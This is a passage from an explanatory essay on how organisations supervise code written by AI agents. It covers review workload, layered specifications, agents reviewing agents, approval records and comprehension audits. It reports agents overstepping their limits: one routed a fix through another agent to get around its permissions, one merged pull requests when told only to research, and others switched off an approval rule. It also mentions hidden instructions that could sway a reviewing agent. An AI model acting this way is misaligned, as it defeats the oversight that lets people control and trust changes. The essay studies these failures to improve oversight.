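These figures are assumptions, because Kang had no data from a company using the system. They also describe the speed of the work, not the reviewer's workload. If 30 per cent of the shop's 150 weekly changes needed a person, Mara would have 45 to review:

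300 minutes ÷ 45 changes ≈ 6.7 minutes each

That is much better than two minutes, but still less than the ten she had before the agent arrived.

Companies are already sorting code changes by risk. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" in which Amazon required two-person review for changes to around 335 critical systems. According to the blogger Simon Willison, people at Anthropic still review critical changes to Claude Code, but the team increasingly relies on automated review for the product's "outer layers".

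A company needs some measure of harm to decide how much review is enough. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, wrote that the team aims for the least human review time that doesn't increase reverts (changes that developers undo) or incidents. This is a sensible target for faults that people notice quickly, but the gift card rule wasn't that kind of fault.

### Deciding before and after the code

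People can also make decisions at points where there is less to read. For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five software practitioners about how they supervise AI-written code. One said that reviewing such code by hand typically took three to four times as long as generating it.

The practitioners responded by splitting supervision into three layers. They wrote specifications and instructions to guide the agent. Automatic checks then stopped any code that broke a known rule. People concentrated on what the checks could not judge, such as whether a change suited the long-term design of the system. One practitioner estimated that two-thirds of the time now went into refining the specification. Another wanted to automate every rule that mattered: "If a rule is relevant, it must be enforced through linting" (automatically checking code against set rules).

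At Mara's shop, the manager could read the agent's plan before the agent wrote any code. A line about treating gift cards as suspicious would be easier to notice there than in the finished program, and Claude Code users do reject far more plans than permission prompts. Tomas could write a test that requests a valid refund with each payment method. Before release, the shop could run the new code on last month's claims and list the ones it would refuse. The manager could read that list without knowing how to program.

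Layered supervision mainly protects tracking, because the code has to change when somebody changes the specification or the tests. It works less well when people haven't written down their reasons. If Tomas had tested only card payments, the gift card rule would have passed. The practitioners also accepted that they could not turn every assumption about a system into a rule, and one described code that was "functionally correct, but nobody understands why".

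In another practitioner's project, AI-generated changes piled up for several months because there weren't enough people to review them. By the time the team noticed the design problems, it had to rebuild a substantial feature from scratch. The practitioner thought that people working without AI would have produced less code and might have noticed sooner. This is one person's recollection, and Stolze and Strässle also cited an experiment with 151 professional developers that found no significant difference in how easily others could maintain code written with and without AI. Still, the story shows how a team can lose the time it saved with AI when reviewers fall behind.

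*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu et al., 2026) reports that some developers knowingly accepted code they did not understand because they were under pressure to deliver. One said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code." Earlier decisions would help such a developer only if the schedule also allowed time to act on them.

The interviews only show what five people say they do, so they are not evidence that layered supervision leads to fewer mistakes. One of the five, the practitioner who wanted every rule automated, is a co-author of the paper. Layered supervision also moves some of the work instead of removing it, since somebody has to spend those hours on the specification.

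### Agents that check agents

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) proposes letting agents replace most human review. He argues that requiring people to review everything agents write is a "dead end", because the queue keeps growing and tired reviewers approve whatever looks right. An independent agent would review the code instead, and people would handle high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code for which a named person must answer.

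Monperrus considered several objections. A reviewing agent may approve faulty code without signalling any doubt, so he suggested running several independent agents, possibly based on different models, and requiring them to agree. If the same kind of model writes and reviews the code, it may overlook its own typical security flaws, so he proposed using reviewing agents that specialise in security. An attacker could hide instructions in the code that persuade the reviewing agent to approve it, and he accepted that nobody had fully solved this problem. He argued that people should deal with ethical questions when they set the requirements and when they monitor the finished product.

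The last reply is partly right, since the shop should have decided how to treat gift cards before anyone reviewed code. But Monperrus also kept a role for people when a change depends on requirements that no agent has been given. The refund change depended on such a requirement, though nobody knew it at the time.

In Ferris and Bonilla's case, a woman without formal software training used coding agents to build a platform for an American healthcare practice, including scheduling and payroll. She also relied on agents for most of the checking. One agent wrote the code, and another, which had not seen the first one's conversation, reviewed it. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question and compared their answers.

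She alone approved each plan, tried the result in a private copy of the platform and decided whether to release it. She also chose which lessons the agents would carry into later sessions. The agents had no access to the practice's live data. These controls gave her real power to intervene, though she could not have fixed the code herself.

Her checks were fairly broad. Ferris and Bonilla compared them with 84 items from four security standards that nobody had consulted when creating the checks, and found that they covered 69 (82 per cent). An item counted as covered if a relevant check existed, so the result does not show that the platform was secure.

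Several checks turned out to be misleading. Some monitors confirmed that the steps in a backup had run, but not that the backup was usable. One audit stopped running and reported no failure. One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result. If 10 out of 100 checks had silently stopped and the other 90 had passed, it would have shown a pass rate of 100%.

The worst incident happened when a monitor misclassified a long but legitimate task as a failure and repeatedly attempted an automatic repair, which disrupted the practice's operations. The monitor would have done less damage if it had been limited to sending alerts.

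The operator concluded that the checks themselves needed checking. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she said. She recreated old faults to see whether the tests would catch them. This is a good habit for anyone who cannot read the code, but it works only for faults they already know about. She could also judge a page or a button by trying it, but for a backup she had to rely on what the software reported. Ferris and Bonilla studied only one platform and could not show that her methods led to fewer defects.

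Anthropic uses similar methods on a much larger scale. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton wrote that several agents, each with a narrow task, review every pull request. New reviewing agents can only comment at first, and the security team plants malicious changes to test them. People later examine a sample of the automatic approvals, weighted toward risky ones. Clinton estimated that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

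Clinton also described an agent that investigates faults but has no permission to release a fix. After a model upgrade, it asked another agent that could write code to push the fix. A human review stopped the attempt. Anthropic concluded that an agent's limits have to cover its access to other agents as well as its own permissions.

Some evidence suggests that agents can approve routine changes safely. Clinton cited the software company Intercom, which automatically approves 19 per cent of its pull requests. Its deployments doubled, while downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35 per cent. But other changes at Intercom may have contributed. Anthropic also has a reason to choose favourable examples, since it sells reviewing agents. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that the company launched a test version of another set of these agents in November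 2026.

### Recording who really decided

When agents both write and review code, an approval may no longer show that a person decided anything. Adam Manji reports in *Who Approved This?* that he discovered this while preparing for a security audit. He is the technical lead at Bashi AI, a London company that builds software to analyse borrowers' financial documents for credit funds. He ran many Claude Code sessions at once, and they acted through his GitHub account.

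From 3 October 2026, the company enforced a rule that every change to its main code needed a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. By 16 October, 263 changes had gone in, excluding those made by an automatic updating tool, and all of them complied. But for 71 of them, or 27 per cent, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of these cases, the change itself also showed signs of an agent's work, so it may be that no person wrote or checked the change, even though GitHub recorded one person approving another's work.

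Manji made some of the decisions on those 71 changes himself, and an agent passed them on. He left the others to the agent. He kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now find out.

An approval record of this kind shows which account approved which version, and when. It doesn't show who made the decision or what they read. It can also hide a disagreement. One engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and both changes went in without the fix.

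An engineer approved each of the other 192 changes, but that doesn't prove the engineer read them closely either. One of the two engineers told Manji that agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the reviews. The engineer checked the agents' findings and made the final decision, usually after reading a good part of the change but not every line. Both engineers thought review mattered most when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data. That kind of test would also have helped Mara, since nothing in the refund code showed that the new rule was wrong.

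Written rules did little to restrain the agents. One agent, told only to research and report, merged two pull requests. Others temporarily switched off the approval rule before the company began enforcing it continuously. The team had turned 45 corrections into standing rules for agents, but only three had a technical mechanism behind them, and seven had a partial one.

Manji proposed giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from people. Agents could still comment on changes and merge them, but could not alter the approval rule. A person would record each decision through a channel no agent could use. The team would state what an approval means, for example that the person had checked an agent's findings without reading every line.

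These measures would make it much easier to trace a decision to a person, but they would not show that the person understood the change, just as the record of Mara's click does not.

Some organisations prefer to record an agent's approval openly. GitHub offers an option, off by default, that lets its Copilot agent supply a required approval (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). Administrators can limit it to certain files, so the shop could allow it for the website's colours and forbid it for the refund code. The Linux kernel project is stricter about authorship. According to *Vibe Coding*, its contributors must label AI-assisted code, and an agent may not sign the statement that certifies a developer's identity.

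Separate accounts are easy to set up, but making the approval decisions takes time. In less than three weeks, agents submitted 86 approvals of colleagues' changes through Manji's account. Spending ten minutes reviewing each change himself would have taken him more than five hours a week. Three days after the study ended, the agents were still using his account, though he planned to change this before the audit.

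### Keeping reviewers attentive

Choosing the right changes to review only helps if reviewers keep paying attention, but Yu and colleagues found that reviewers tend to approve more of agents' code as they gain experience with it. One remedy is to make people explain a change before it goes live. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* describes a coding agent set up to quiz developers about the code and block the code until they can explain it.

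*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, proposes a more formal version for companies that develop the most advanced AI. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, somewhat like examiners at a thesis defence. Those people could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the people responsible understood it.

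Auditors would not need to examine everything. If a proportion *p* of all work would fail an audit, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* random audits is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only one piece in 20 would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. Random audits are therefore a good way to discover that a team has largely stopped understanding its work, but they are likely to miss a single problem, such as one gift card rule.

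Comprehension audits also take time. Seventeen 90-minute meetings would take each participant about 25 hours, not counting the auditors' preparation. A small shop could hold much shorter meetings. The threat of an audit may make people more careful, and Bodkin and colleagues cited an earlier experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more. But no company has yet tried these audits, and an employee could prepare in advance or fear punishment for an honest answer. To prevent this, the auditors would give little notice, and the company would have to promise not to penalise anyone for failing.

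Planting errors tests attention more directly. If two in every 100 changes that Mara sees are bad, adding eight faulty ones would raise the share to 10 in 108, or about one in 11, and the shop would learn how many of the planted ones she catches. Reviewing the extra eight would take her 16 minutes at her present speed. The shop would have to prevent the planted faults from going live and vary them so that she didn't just learn to recognise them. Anthropic's team already tests its reviewing agents this way, but that doesn't show how well the method would keep people alert.

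Rotating reviewers brings in someone who has not seen months of harmless changes from the same agent. Bodkin and colleagues recommended rotation for auditors but had no trial to support it. Rotating every few months would not stop attention from fading within a single session, as happened with the people who approved permission prompts. A newcomer would also know less about refunds. But if Mara and Tomas took turns, the shop would at least have two people who understood the payment code.

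The shop could also limit how much it asks anyone to review. Some developers in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* limit each change to a size that a person can meaningfully check. This can fail if the agent splits a large change into small pieces. At Bashi AI, an engineer approved eight linked pull requests within ten minutes. An agent then merged seven of them into the remaining one in 58 seconds. The engineer later approved the combined change of 1,325 lines across 56 files, but it is unclear from the record how closely the engineer examined the whole.

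A limit on the total number of changes is harder to evade but reduces output more. If Mara went back to spending ten minutes on each change, the shop would make only a fifth as many changes each week.

### Who has reason to pay?

Review took a lot of time even before agents. Monperrus cited a study of Google to estimate that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working hours on it. The shop's manager can easily see those hours and the extra changes that agents produce. A wrongful refusal harms the customer first, and the customer may never complain. A manager who compares only the figures on the screen will probably conclude that careful review is not worth the time.

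Someone outside the company can change that calculation. Manji began examining his company's approvals because prospective clients had asked how it protected their confidential documents. A bank has a regulator that asks similar questions. A small shop may have neither, so its own interest in honest customers has to be reason enough. The shop could still have time for careful review if it limited that review to the right changes. If 15 changes a week affected who gets paid, spending ten minutes on each would take two and a half hours, half the time Mara already has.

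The work of checking can also fall on the wrong person within a company. Whoever asks the agent for a change gets the credit for finishing quickly, while the reviewer has to work out what it does. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues found that 158 of 225 practitioners considered AI-written changes harder to approve than human ones. Forty-seven of those 158 mentioned problems with ownership, accountability or communication, such as having no author who could explain the code. In their other study, they argued that projects should make the demands on reviewers visible before a generated change uses up reviewers' time. The shop could do this by requiring the person who sends a change to explain whom it affects, so that whoever gains from the agent's speed also does some of the checking.

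It is easier to find companies that profit from automated review than anyone who profits from giving Mara more time. AI companies can charge for the agent that writes the code and again for the one that checks it. Clinton noted that most scanning tools charge by use, so the bill grows with the amount of code.

AI companies have the same problem with comprehension audits, since a company that pauses a release may fall behind its rivals. Bodkin and colleagues thought a legal requirement covering all competitors would be the strongest protection. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise includes testing whether staff understand what they are building.
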